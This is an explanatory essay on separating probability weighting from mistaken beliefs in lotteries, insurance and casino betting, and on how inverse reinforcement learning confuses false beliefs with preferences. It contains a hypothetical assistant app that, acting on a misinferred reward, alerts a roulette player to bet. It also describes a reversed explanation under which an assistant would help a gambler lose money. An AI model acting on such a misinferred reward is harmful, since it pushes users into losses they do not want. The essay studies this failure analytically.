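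Suppose a ticket has a 1 per cent chance of paying $100, and the player values money in proportion to its amount. If she knows the odds but gives them a weight of 5.5 per cent, the ticket is worth $5.50 to her. It is worth the same to someone who doesn't weight probabilities but believes the chance is 5.5 per cent. This equivalence holds for any utility curve, as long as both people share it. The first person multiplies the utilities of winning and losing by w(p) and 1 − w(p), where w(p) is the weight she gives to the known probability p. The second multiplies them by q and 1 − q, where q is the probability he believes. If q equals w(p), they make the same choice.

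### Telling a weight from a belief

The simplest way to separate a mistaken belief from overweighting is to tell the player the odds and then ask what she thinks her chance of winning is. If the true chance is 1 per cent and she answers 5.5 per cent, she has a mistaken belief. If she answers 1 per cent and still pays $5 for the ticket, she may be overweighting that chance, but she may also like risk or enjoy playing.

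Bets with two prizes can help separate mistaken beliefs from risk preferences when nobody has asked players what they believe. In the 1992 theory, the best prize gets the weight w(p), where p is its chance, and the next best gets whatever its chance adds to the total weight. Suppose an urn holds 100 numbered balls, and ball 7 pays $100 while ball 8 pays $50. The chance of winning something is 2 per cent, which has a weight of 8.1 per cent. The $100 prize gets a weight of 5.5 per cent and the $50 prize gets the remaining 2.6. If the prizes swap balls, the weights move with them, so a player who follows the theory and has no mistaken beliefs doesn't care which ball carries which prize. Someone who thinks ball 7 is lucky wants it to carry the $100. But this test misses a person who thinks that she herself is lucky and tends to win the big prize whichever ball it is on.

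Adding a bet against the ball can also help distinguish probability weighting from mistaken belief. The weighting player values a bet that pays $100 if ball 7 is drawn at $5.50, and a bet that pays $100 if any other ball is drawn at $91.20. These values add up to $96.70, although the two bets together always pay $100. For a person with a mistaken belief, the values would add up to exactly $100, because her subjective probabilities add up to one. This comparison assumes that both people have linear utility.

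Researchers who use records of real choices rarely have such tests. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (2013), Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues studied 4,170 American households that bought car and home insurance from one company. Each household chose its deductibles, the amounts it would pay towards a claim. The researchers used the company's claims records to estimate each household's chance of a claim, then compared it with the chance implied by the household's choices. Households with a 2 per cent chance of a claim chose as though it were 8 per cent, those with a 5 per cent chance as though it were 11, and those with a 10 per cent chance as though it were 16.

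The researchers could separate these distortions from ordinary risk aversion because households had more than two deductibles to choose from. Suppose a household with a 5 per cent chance of a claim will pay $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500. It may be risk-neutral but treat the chance as 10 per cent, in which case it would pay another $25 to cut the deductible to $250. Or it may treat the chance correctly but be quite risk-averse, in which case it would pay only another $18.61, because risk aversion matters less when the possible loss is smaller.

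But the insurer's records don't include households' own estimates of their chance of a claim. A household that acts as though a 5 per cent chance were 11 per cent may know the true figure and give it extra weight, or may believe the figure is 11 per cent. Barseghyan and colleagues say their data can't distinguish the two, just as exacta odds couldn't at the racetrack. They add that the difference hardly matters for predicting simple choices like these but does matter for policy, because teaching households about their risks makes more sense if the households have misjudged those risks.

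### How sales respond to jackpots and prices

Lotteries publish their odds, and their prizes change often enough for researchers to see what buyers respond to. In *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2023) studied 2,035 drawings of Mega Millions and Powerball, the two largest American lottery games, between June 2010 and February 2020. By the end of that period, a ticket for either game cost $2 and had a roughly 1 in 300 million chance of winning the jackpot.

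Three features of these games served as natural experiments. When nobody wins the jackpot, the money rolls over to the next drawing, and whether this happens is a matter of luck, given the number of tickets sold. In California, a court ruling led the lottery to share out its smaller prizes in the same way, so the second prize rolls over too. Powerball's second prize there ranged from $183,000 to $7.7 million in 2014. Ticket prices also doubled from $1 to $2, for Powerball in January 2012 and for Mega Millions in October 2017.

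| Change | Effect on ticket sales |
|---|---|
| Jackpot's expected value rises by 10 cents per ticket | Up about 19% |
| Second prize's expected value rises by 10 cents per ticket | No clear change |
| Price falls by 10 cents | Up about 5% |

At Powerball's current odds, adding about $29 million to the jackpot raises its expected value by 10 cents. Sales of other lottery games stayed the same, so the extra sales did not come from them.

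A cautious buyer who took the odds at face value would respond more to the price. A price cut saves her 10 cents for certain, while the bigger jackpot gives her the same amount on average, but only if she has already become a multimillionaire and has little use for more. Lockwood and colleagues express this as

(response to jackpot) / (response to price) = (Φ / π) × m′,

where π is the true chance of winning, Φ is the weight the buyer gives it, and m′ is the value of an extra dollar to a jackpot winner compared with its value to her now. The ratio on the left is about 3.4. If an extra dollar is worth no more to a winner, m′ is at most 1, so the buyer must give the jackpot at least 3.4 times its true chance.

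The researchers assume that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so an extra dollar is worth very little to a winner and the jackpot's probability needs a much larger weight to explain why people buy tickets. They estimate that buyers weight the jackpot at 221 times its true probability, treating odds of 1 in 292 million as if they were about 1 in 1.3 million.

Love of risk could also produce the ratio of 3.4, if an extra dollar were worth 3.4 times as much to a winner. Lockwood and colleagues assume this isn't so, citing other evidence against such utility curves. The second prize is another reason to doubt this explanation, because a buyer who took all the odds at face value would have to find extra money nearly worthless after winning $1 million but very valuable after winning a jackpot.

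Tversky and Kahneman's formula doesn't fit these sales either, because it predicts that sales respond more to the second prize than to the jackpot. A simpler rule fits better. It gives any prize the buyer might win a fixed weight plus 0.35 times its chance. With the researchers' estimates, the second prize, at odds of 1 in 11.7 million, also gets a weight of about 1 in 1.3 million. Buyers act almost as though all small chances were the same, so adding $29 million to one prize attracts them far more than adding $1.2 million to another.

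This rule describes what buyers do, but not why. Players may be unable to grasp the difference between two tiny probabilities. They may enjoy dreaming about a jackpot, and the dream may be much the same at any odds. Or they may not know how large the second prize is, because the lottery advertises only the jackpot. Lockwood and colleagues list these possibilities and point out that someone who gets a fixed amount of fun from any chance of winning will behave as if she overweights small probabilities.

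### Asking lottery players about their mistakes

The researchers surveyed a random sample of Americans in April 2020 to find out how much of lottery demand comes from error. The 2,879 people whose answers passed basic checks reported their lottery spending and answered questions meant to detect six kinds of bias.

| Bias | What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor self-control | Do you play too little, too much or the right amount? | 71% said the right amount |
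| Financial illiteracy | Eight questions on finance and arithmetic | People with low incomes made more errors |
| Statistical mistakes | The chance of heads after a streak, the spread of heads in 1,000 flips, and the average value of four lotteries | 29% of answers about streaks and 69% of average values were wrong |
| Overconfidence | How much would you win back, and how much would the average player? | 65% gave the same figure for both |
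| Wrong expected returns | What share of lottery revenue goes to prizes? | The average answer was 29%, and the truth is 60% |
| Overestimated happiness | How much would another $100,000 raise life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10? | The average answer was 2.3 points, against an estimated 0.07 |

The survey also measured three preferences: willingness to take risks, whether people found the lottery fun, and whether they enjoyed imagining life after a win. A regression related the logarithm of monthly spending (plus $1) to the biases, controlling for these preferences, income, education and other characteristics.

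Suppose someone spends $20 a month and is one standard deviation worse than the unbiased benchmark on self-control, financial literacy and statistical reasoning. The regression gives these biases coefficients of 0.281, 0.123 and 0.101, which add up to 0.505. Her predicted spending without them is

21 / e<sup>0.505</sup> − 1 = $11.67,

or 42 per cent less. When Lockwood and colleagues made the same calculation for everyone in the survey, using all six biases, they predicted that unbiased Americans would spend 43 per cent less on lotteries. The figure was 46 per cent for households with incomes below $50,000 and 40 per cent for those above $100,000.

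Some errors worked in the other direction. People thought lotteries paid out less than half of what they really do, and the regression implies that this pessimism reduced spending by about 10 per cent. Many lottery players are wrong about their returns, like the sports bettors who expected to break even, but the lottery players' typical error should discourage them from playing.

### What the 43 per cent includes

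The 43 per cent is the share of purchases due to bias only if the regression has isolated the effect of bias on spending. It has not done so if people who do badly on the statistics questions also differ from others in another way that leads them to play, such as having more friends who buy tickets. The researchers warn that their predictions are not causal effects. In a 2022 version, Lockwood and colleagues wrote that the measures of bias "statistically account for" 43 per cent of purchases.

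The bias must also cause the spending rather than result from it. This is doubtful for self-control, which had the largest coefficient, because people who buy a lot of tickets have more reason to say they play too much. If heavy spending led to that answer, the regression would overestimate the effect of self-control on spending.

Other problems could make the figure too low. A player may find the lottery fun partly because she overestimates her chances. The regression holds fun constant, so it leaves out any effect her error has through fun. Adding the preference measures reduced the coefficients on bias. The survey may also have missed some biases. None of its six measures was a player's own estimate of her chance of winning a jackpot, so the 43 per cent is not the share of spending due to misjudged odds.

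Enjoyment is probably a large part of the other 57 per cent, because whether someone thought the lottery seemed fun predicted spending much better than any of the biases did. That share also includes any bias that the survey missed and any weighting of the odds that people would endorse.

To judge whether lotteries do more good than harm, Lockwood and colleagues had to decide how much of the overweighting to count as an error. They chose 30 per cent of the gap between the weight players put on each prize and its true chance, because removing that share would reduce spending by 43 per cent. They treated the other 70 per cent as a preference, covering things like the pleasure of anticipation, and calculated which ticket would be best for society.

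| How much of the overweighting is error | Best ticket price | Best expected value of jackpot | Best tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.41 | $1.06 | −5% |
| Baseline estimate (about 30%) | $2.78 | $0.75 | 58% |
| Twice the baseline | $3.80 | $0.44 | 77% |

The tax rate is the share of the ticket price that the government keeps, including income tax on prizes. It was about 70 per cent for the two games in early 2020. If all the overweighting is a preference, the best policy in the model is a small subsidy, because poorer people buy more tickets and a dollar counts for more in the model when they have it. If the error is more than 2.19 times the baseline, or about two-thirds of the overweighting, the model implies that a lottery like those of early 2020 makes people worse off overall. The same sales figures can therefore support either a subsidy or the conclusion that the lottery does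 harm, depending on how much of the overweighting one regards as a mistake.

### A plan that the gambler does not keep

A gambler who weights probabilities can also be wrong about what he will do later. Barberis shows this with a casino that offers a series of coin flips. His main example has five rounds, but three are enough to show how it works.

Suppose a gambler wins or loses $10 on each flip of a coin he knows is fair, and he can leave at any time. He values gains in proportion to their amount, feels losses 1.5 times as strongly, and weights the probabilities of both by Tversky and Kahneman's formula with δ = 0.61. He would refuse a single flip, because the formula gives each outcome a weight of 0.421, and 0.421 × 10 − 0.421 × 15 is less than zero.

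But he can plan to leave if he loses the first flip, and to keep playing after a win until he has used all three flips or fallen back to zero. That gives him a 1 in 8 chance of winning $30, a 1 in 8 chance of winning $10, and an even chance of losing $10. A 1 in 8 chance has a weight of 0.208 and a 1 in 4 chance has a weight of 0.291, so the plan is worth

30 × 0.208 + 10 × (0.291 − 0.208) − 15 × 0.421 = 75 cents.

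He therefore enters the casino, attracted by the small chance of $30.

Suppose he wins twice and is $20 ahead. He had planned to bet again at this point, but he now has an even chance of reaching $30, and he gives that chance a weight of 0.421 instead of 0.5. Betting is worth 0.421 × 30 + 0.579 × 10, or about $18.40, to him, so he takes his $20 and leaves.

Suppose instead that he loses the first flip. Leaving with a $10 loss feels like −15 to him. Another flip would either bring him back to zero or leave him $20 down, and that gamble feels like −30 × 0.421, or about −12.6. So he stays, and if he loses again he stays for the third flip too.

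| Final result | Chance if he keeps to his plan | Chance as he actually plays |
|---|---|---|
| Wins $30 | 1/8 | – |
| Wins $20 | – | 1/4 |
| Wins $10 | 1/8 | – |
| Breaks even | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Loses $10 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Loses $30 | – | 1/8 |

Both columns average zero, but he values them very differently. By his own weights, the way he actually plays is worth about −$4.80 at the start, so he would have stayed home if he had foreseen it. Barberis distinguishes gamblers who don't foresee the change from those who do. Those who do may refuse to enter, or may bring only a little cash and leave their bank cards at home so that they have to stop when they lose.

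The first gambler knows the odds of every flip and would turn down any single flip offered on its own. His mistaken belief is about his own future choices. An observer who saw him keep betting after losses might wrongly conclude that he thought a win was due or that he loved risk.

The model doesn't predict that everybody will gamble. A gambler with the typical values that Barberis takes from Tversky and Kahneman, including stronger loss aversion, refuses to enter a five-round casino. Barberis also suspects that the enjoyment of gambling matters at least as much in real casinos as anything in his model.

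### Planned and actual stopping

People change their plans in the way Barberis predicts. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) compares plans with later decisions in a series of experiments and in data from a brokerage that recorded traders' plans in advance. A 2020 draft by Heimer and colleagues gives sample sizes of 190,000 for the brokerage data and 940 for two experiments.

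In both settings, people accepted risk as part of a plan to continue after gains and stop after losses. Once they had started, they took their gains early and chased their losses. More people accepted the risk when the researchers offered to hold them to their plan.

The gambler's fallacy doesn't easily explain this pattern. Someone who thinks that losses make a win more likely should plan from the start to continue after losing. She might start to feel that a win is due only once she is losing, but then her belief has changed during play, and we can't infer much about it from her original plan. New information could also give a trader good reason to change her mind, but this is less likely in an experiment where the odds are fixed.

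The response to the offer suggests that some people foresee the problem, since someone who was sure she would follow her plan would gain nothing from a promise to hold her to it. Like the sports bettors who valued a bonus for betting less, people who accept the risk only with such a promise seem to prefer their earlier plans to their later choices. But the gamblers who most need the promise may not see why they would want it.

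### Is the weight an error or an attitude?

The argument that probability weighting is a mistake starts from this kind of conflict. The casino gambler wants a third flip when he makes his plan but rejects it when the time comes, although neither the coin nor the prizes have changed. This can't happen to someone who maximises expected utility. If the flip isn't worth taking when she is $20 ahead, a plan that includes it is worse than the same plan without it. On this view, the weights are a distortion that a person would want to correct if she noticed it, as she would an error in arithmetic.

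The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the opposite position. In her theory of risk-weighted expected utility, a gamble with two outcomes is worth

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the subjective probability of the better outcome. The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. It says how much a chance of doing better than the worst case should count, and Buchak argues that reasonable people can differ about this, as they can about how much they value the outcomes themselves. A cautious person might set r(p) at p², so that an even chance of improvement counts for only a quarter. A lottery player might set r(0.01) at 0.055. She would then pay up to $5.50 for the $100 ticket while believing, correctly, that it wins one time in a hundred.

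A defender of this view can reply that, at the start of the evening, the third flip gives the casino gambler a small chance of a large overall win. Once he is $20 ahead, it is just a coin flip between $30 and $10. Someone who cares about the overall spread of results can consistently want the flip as part of the evening but not on its own. But this defence justifies only his probability weights. If he wrongly expects to follow his plan, he is still making a mistake that leaves him worse off by his own standards.

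The weights can also lead to conflicting decisions about the same tickets. Suppose a player can buy the $100 ticket for $2 each week. Judged one at a time, each ticket is worth $5.50 to her, so she buys it. But over 100 weeks she will probably win no more than twice, and much better outcomes are very unlikely. If she applies the same weights to the 100 tickets as a single gamble, they are worth only about $108 to her, well below the $200 they cost. So she would refuse the series, although she accepts every ticket in it. She can keep her attitude to risk and still decide that she should apply it to the series instead of to each ticket.

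Asking players to reflect on such conflicts could therefore provide useful evidence. A researcher could check that a player knows the odds, show her the value she puts on one ticket and on a hundred, and let her change either choice. If she gave up the single tickets, that would suggest she had not endorsed the weights that led her to buy them, at least for tickets bought one by one. If she understood the comparison and kept buying, it would be harder to call her weighting an error. Her answer might still depend on which choice she saw first, or on what she thought the researcher wanted.

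Regret is harder to interpret, because most tickets lose and a buyer can wish she had kept her $2 without thinking that she decided badly. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that most people in the researchers' surveys expressed no regret about buying lottery tickets, unlike people asked about smoking, drinking or gambling. In the 2020 survey, more people said they played too little than too much. These answers are evidence against the idea that most players are giving in to temptation. They are weaker evidence about whether overweighting is a mistake, because a player who has never noticed how much weight she gives to a tiny chance has no reason to regret it. Asking her would be more informative after she had seen what a hundred tickets were worth to her, but before she knew whether this week's ticket had won.

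## Why does inverse reinforcement learning mistake false beliefs for preferences?

An economist who infers a gambler's preferences from her bets has to make assumptions about her beliefs. Algorithms that infer preferences from behaviour also need such assumptions, and most assume that the person's beliefs are correct. The best-known of these algorithms use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which takes a record of someone's actions and infers a reward function, a numerical description of what that person wants.

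Engineers use IRL for goals that are easier to demonstrate than to write down, such as driving well. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published application, which inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Most people know roughly how long their usual routes take, so assuming that their beliefs are correct probably does little harm. The same assumption can do more harm when applied to roulette players, who may misjudge their odds.

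### Roulette as a decision problem

IRL usually describes a person's situation as a Markov decision process. The table shows the parts of this process for a player at an American roulette wheel who can bet $1 on red or sit out the next spin.

| Part | Meaning | For the roulette player |
|---|---|---|
| State | What matters to the decision at that moment | The last few results and how much money she has |
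| Action | Something she can do | Bet $1 on red, or pass |
| Transition probabilities | The chance that an action leads to each possible next state | If she bets, an 18/38 chance of being $1 richer and a 20/38 chance of being $1 poorer |
| Reward | How much she values an action and its result | Money won or lost, plus any enjoyment |

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from actions to a reward, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and searches for the actions that earn the most of it. In the standard set-up, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes, the algorithm is given the transition probabilities but not the reward, and it searches for a reward that would make the observed behaviour the best available.

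The value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of being in the next state, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less. The probabilities p that guide a player's choice are the ones she believes. Standard methods use the true ones instead.

A player who always took the most valuable action would never bet on some spins and pass on others in the same state. Many IRL methods therefore assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

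P(a | s) = e<sup>kQ(s, a)</sup> / Σ e<sup>kQ(s, a′)</sup>.

The sum covers all the actions she could take, and k measures how sensitive her choices are to value. If k is 0, she chooses at random, and if k is very large, she almost always takes the best action. If k is 10 per dollar and she has two actions, one worth 10 cents more than the other, she takes the more valuable one 73 per cent of the time.

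Economists use the same formula in dynamic discrete choice, a method for inferring preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust explain that economists and computer scientists interpret it differently. Economists assume that the player always takes the best action, but that an observer can't see everything that affects its value. She might pass on one spin because her drink has just arrived. Computer scientists treat the variation in her choices as error or as a preference for varied behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the economists' model and the most common version of IRL predict exactly the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell from a record of the player's bets whether she passed by mistake or for a good reason.

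### One set of bets, two explanations

Suppose that after five blacks in a row, the player bets $1 on red 90 per cent of the time and passes 10 per cent of the time. Let k be 10 per dollar, and let passing have a value of zero. She is nine times as likely to bet as to pass, so

e<sup>10Q</sup> = 9, which gives Q = 0.22.

The bet must be worth 22 cents more to her than passing. If she puts the chance of red at q and gets enjoyment worth b dollars from betting on red after a run of blacks, then

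q − (1 − q) + b = 0.22.

This is one equation with two unknowns. A standard algorithm sets q at the true chance, 18/38. The bet then loses 5.3 cents on average, so the algorithm must infer a bonus of about 27 cents. But if she gets no enjoyment from the bet, a believed chance of about 61 per cent fits just as well. She would believe this if she expected coloured results to switch colour 64 per cent of the time, only slightly above the 60 per cent switching rate that people tend to regard as random.

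| Believed chance of red | Inferred bonus for betting |
|---|---|
| 47.4% (correct) | 27 cents |
| 50% | 22 cents |
| 55% | 12 cents |
| 61% | None |
| 65% | −8 cents |

Every row predicts that she bets 90 per cent of the time. In the last row she dislikes betting but does it because she expects to profit.

Economists call the assumption of correct beliefs rational expectations. Rawat and Rust describe it as "a strong identifying assumption", because it removes beliefs from the unknowns. Some methods make this assumption explicitly, by estimating the transition probabilities from records and treating them as the person's beliefs. Model-free methods instead learn directly from what happened after each action, but Rawat and Rust point out that they make the same assumption implicitly. At the roulette table, both kinds of method would learn from the wheel's actual results, so more data would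 not correct the mistake and would only make the algorithm's estimate of a 27-cent bonus more precise.

The inferred reward has absorbed the player's false belief. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn of the same problem in travel studies, where a flexible reward can absorb the effects of congestion, data errors or unavailable routes. They stress that an algorithm can match people's observed routes without recovering their preferences.

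An error about beliefs distorts the inferred reward more in some problems than in others. For one spin of roulette, each percentage point of error changes the bonus by only 2 cents. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that no standard model of behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality, is robust to even slight errors in the transition probabilities. Their standard for robustness is strict, because the inferred reward must be close to the true reward whatever the true reward is.

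Boltzmann rationality tolerates a wrong value of k, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Halving k doubles every inferred reward, which leaves the person's preferences in the same order. The roulette example is more sensitive to k because it fixes the value of a dollar. If k were 5, the bonus would be 49 cents, or the believed chance would be 72 per cent.

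### What an assistant would do

Suppose an app learns the player's reward and tries to help her get more of it. If the app infers a 27-cent bonus, it should alert her whenever a nearby table has just had five blacks, because each bet is worth 22 cents to her after the expected loss. If it infers that she wants money but misjudges the odds, it should show her the odds or suggest that she not bet.

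An app that allowed for both explanations might still encourage her. An alert gains her 22 cents if the enjoyment is real and costs her 5.3 cents if it isn't, so it is worth sending unless the app assigns a probability of at least 81 per cent to her being mistaken. A stronger false belief raises that threshold. If she bet 99 per cent of the time, the inferred bonus would be 51 cents, and the app would stop encouraging her only when the probability reached about 90 per cent.

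New choices could separate the two explanations. The table shows how often she would take each option if k stays the same and the bonus is a fixed 27 cents for betting on red after a run of blacks.

| Choice after five blacks | If she gets the bonus and knows the odds | If she believes red has a 61% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Bet $10 on red, or pass | Bets 7% of the time | Almost always bets |
| Bet $1 on black, or pass | Bets 37% of the time | Bets 4% of the time |
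| A free ticket paying $1 on red, or one paying $1 with a known 55% chance | Takes the red ticket 32% of the time | Takes the red ticket 65% of the time |

The $10 bet separates them best because, as with the earlier $10 ticket, a fixed amount of enjoyment can't outweigh the larger expected loss. But if her enjoyment grew in proportion to the stake, she would almost always make the larger bet too. An algorithm that could give every action in every state its own reward could fit any row of the table after the fact, for example by adding a dislike of black.

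### Several rewards can fit even correct beliefs

IRL would not find a unique reward even if everyone knew the odds. Suppose a casino admits a random half of the people who try to enter. One visitor cares only about the games. Another values the games the same way, but also gets 50 cents' worth of pleasure from each attempt to enter and feels a $1 loss whenever she leaves. She needs two attempts on average to get in, so the extra pleasure and loss cancel out. If neither visitor discounts the future, they behave identically.

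The same construction works in general. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r with

r<sub>h</sub>(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

Someone with correct beliefs behaves the same way under r<sub>h</sub> as under r. In the casino example, h is $1 inside the casino and zero outside. Kang shows that, under the standard model, only rewards of the form r<sub>h</sub> fit the same behaviour.

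Rawat and Rust also describe a reward that fits any behaviour. It sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the roulette player, after dividing by k, betting has a reward of −1 cent and passing −23 cents, the same 22-cent difference as before. This reward predicts her choices perfectly, but it only restates them, so it would predict poorly if the odds or the payouts changed.

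One way to choose among these rewards is to fix the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. The roulette calculation set the value of passing to zero. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, because its cost was known. Kang regards the anchor as a harmless convention that doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the model fits perfectly. An analyst who set the reward of leaving the casino to zero would infer that the second visitor cared only about the games. If the casino then began to admit everyone, she would visit less, because she would now get 50 cents of pleasure for each $1 of regret, and the analyst would fail to predict this.

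Rawat and Rust cite a proof that one can identify a person's reward, up to a constant, by observing them in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on such results with a method for choosing which environments to observe.

These proofs depend on the person having correct beliefs in both environments. Suppose the roulette player moves to a European wheel, where the odds are different because there is only one green pocket. An algorithm that has inferred a 27-cent bonus predicts that she will bet on red after five blacks 92.1 per cent of the time. If she instead gets no enjoyment from the bet and still mistakenly expects colours to switch 64 per cent of the time, she will bet 92.6 per cent of the time. An observer would need to watch roughly 10,000 such decisions to detect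 the difference.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

The roulette calculation allowed only one kind of error, a mistaken belief about the chance of red. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make the general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider what an algorithm could infer if it knew nothing about how people reason. They use the term "planner" for the rule that turns a person's reward into behaviour, which includes all of her beliefs, biases and habits of reasoning. The algorithm is given what she would do in every possible state, and has to infer both her planner and her reward.

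Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner (a rule that maps rewards to behaviour) would produce that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. More observations of the person can't help, since the result holds even when everything she would do is already given. Kőszegi and Rabin made a parallel argument about economic choices.

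In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think, based on the probabilities, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his manner that he has the winning cards. Both explanations fit her call, although they involve opposite rewards and opposite beliefs.

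The roulette player's behavior can be explained in ways that differ just as much. Suppose she always bets on red after five blacks and otherwise passes.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks red is due, and maximises expected reward | Money | She wants money and is mistaken |
| Produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
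| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does |
| Thinks red is due, and minimises expected reward | Losing money | She wants to lose money but always works against that aim |

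Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate. The last pair reverses both the reward and the planner of the first, and the two reversals cancel out, so both pairs predict the same behavior. An assistant that accepted the last pair would help the gambler lose money.

They also apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about how badly an assistant can do by acting on the wrong reward. However an assistant acts, there is some possible reward under which its shortfall from the best result is at least half the largest shortfall any assistant could have under any reward. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one referee saw little new in this part because it followed so closely from Everitt's work. The same referee considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution.

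### Why simplicity does not settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The degenerate explanations look contrived, so one might expect this principle to reject them.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a planner and reward fit someone's behaviour, running the planner on the reward generates that behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each degenerate pair needs only that program and a few extra lines. For example, the planner that ignores rewards contains the program for the behaviour, and its reward is zero. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

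The reversed explanation is almost as simple as the original, because it only adds two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planning. "She wants to lose money and plans in the opposite way" is hardly longer than "she wants money and plans like this."

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. An algorithm that looks for the simplest reward finds one that is always zero, and an algorithm that looks for the simplest planner finds one that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs either, though for two of the three they need an extra assumption about how the planner reads the reward.

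These results show that the degenerate explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex. Their reasons are that a sensible explanation must specify the size of every human bias, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating biases from desires.

The conjecture is open to doubt, because the sensible explanation may be the shortest even though it is complex. Suppose the roulette player's bets depend on the last ten colours. There are 1,024 possible sequences of red and black, but a program could generate her bet for each one from the assumptions that she wants money and expects colours to switch. A planner that ignores rewards would need the same information to reproduce her bets, plus extra lines to make it ignore the reward. The sensible explanation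 might be only a few characters shorter, however, and a different programming language could reverse the order.

An assistant has to know which part of its explanation of a person's behavior is the person's goal, because it will try to promote that part. For a physicist who only wants to predict events, it matters little which of two equally simple theories is right if they make the same predictions. So the argument need not rule out using simplicity to choose between physical theories, even though a physicist could likewise replace the laws of nature with a single law that everything happens exactly as it did.

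### What ordinary assumptions rule out

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone can't supply. They acknowledge that we could usually tell what a human Alice wanted by watching her in other situations, such as when she knew Bob's cards, but we would be relying on normative assumptions to do so.

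Two fairly modest assumptions rule out the strangest explanations of the roulette player's behavior. The first is that people choose what they want when a choice is simple and certain. Given this assumption, if she accepts a free $10, we can rule out that she wants to lose money, wants nothing or hates everything she does. Her acceptance alone wouldn't be enough, because the reversed planner would accept the $10 too. The second assumption is that people value results that recur in many situations, such as money and excitement, rather than each action for its own sake. This rules out the explanation that she wants to do whatever she does.

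Both the 27-cent bonus from enjoyment and the false 61 per cent belief are ordinary things for a person to have, so neither assumption distinguishes them. The theorem's most extreme cases are the easiest to rule out, but inverse reinforcement learning can still confuse enjoyment with false belief.

A further assumption can separate her belief about red from her enjoyment of betting. Suppose she enjoys a $2 bet exactly as much as a $1 bet, and she bets $2 on red rather than passing 95 per cent of the time. The larger bet must then be worth 29 cents to her, 7 cents more than the smaller one. The extra dollar adds nothing to her enjoyment, so she must expect to win 7 cents on it. That means she puts the chance of red at about 54 per cent and gets about 15 cents of enjoyment from each bet. If her enjoyment were instead proportional to the stake, changing the stake could not separate her belief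 from her enjoyment.

The general theorem doesn't establish how strong such assumptions must be, but recent work has studied particular cases. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. An observer who assumes only that her mistakes become negligible on average over time can in general learn only her preferred action in each state, such as that she prefers passing to betting, but not by how much. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can estimate the whole reward with a guaranteed limit on the error. But the paper notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to estimate the value of each action perfectly, and a gambler who thinks red is due misjudges the value of betting on it.

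The opposite inference, from known goals to beliefs, has limits too. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an AI system whose goal an observer can measure. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work for ordinary patients. The observer wants to predict which one it would choose for patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by another drug. On a success scale from 0 to 1, the AI's past behaviour is consistent with a belief that the second treatment is up to 0.8 better than the first for these patients, or up to 0.4 worse.

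Some newer methods try to infer a person's beliefs along with the reward, but may still assume that she understands how the world works. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people who act on false beliefs because they remember things badly, but for simplicity it assumes that they know the true transition probabilities. A roulette player in that model could forget how many times black had come up, but she would still know that past spins don't affect the next one.

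## Can an algorithm infer beliefs and preferences together?

An algorithm that assumes a gambler's beliefs are correct will mistake her errors for preferences, but one that assumes nothing about her can't learn what she wants. Researchers have looked for assumptions between these extremes. Some study tasks where they know a person's goal, some consider a short list of possible errors, and some try to learn the errors from data.

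### When the goal is known

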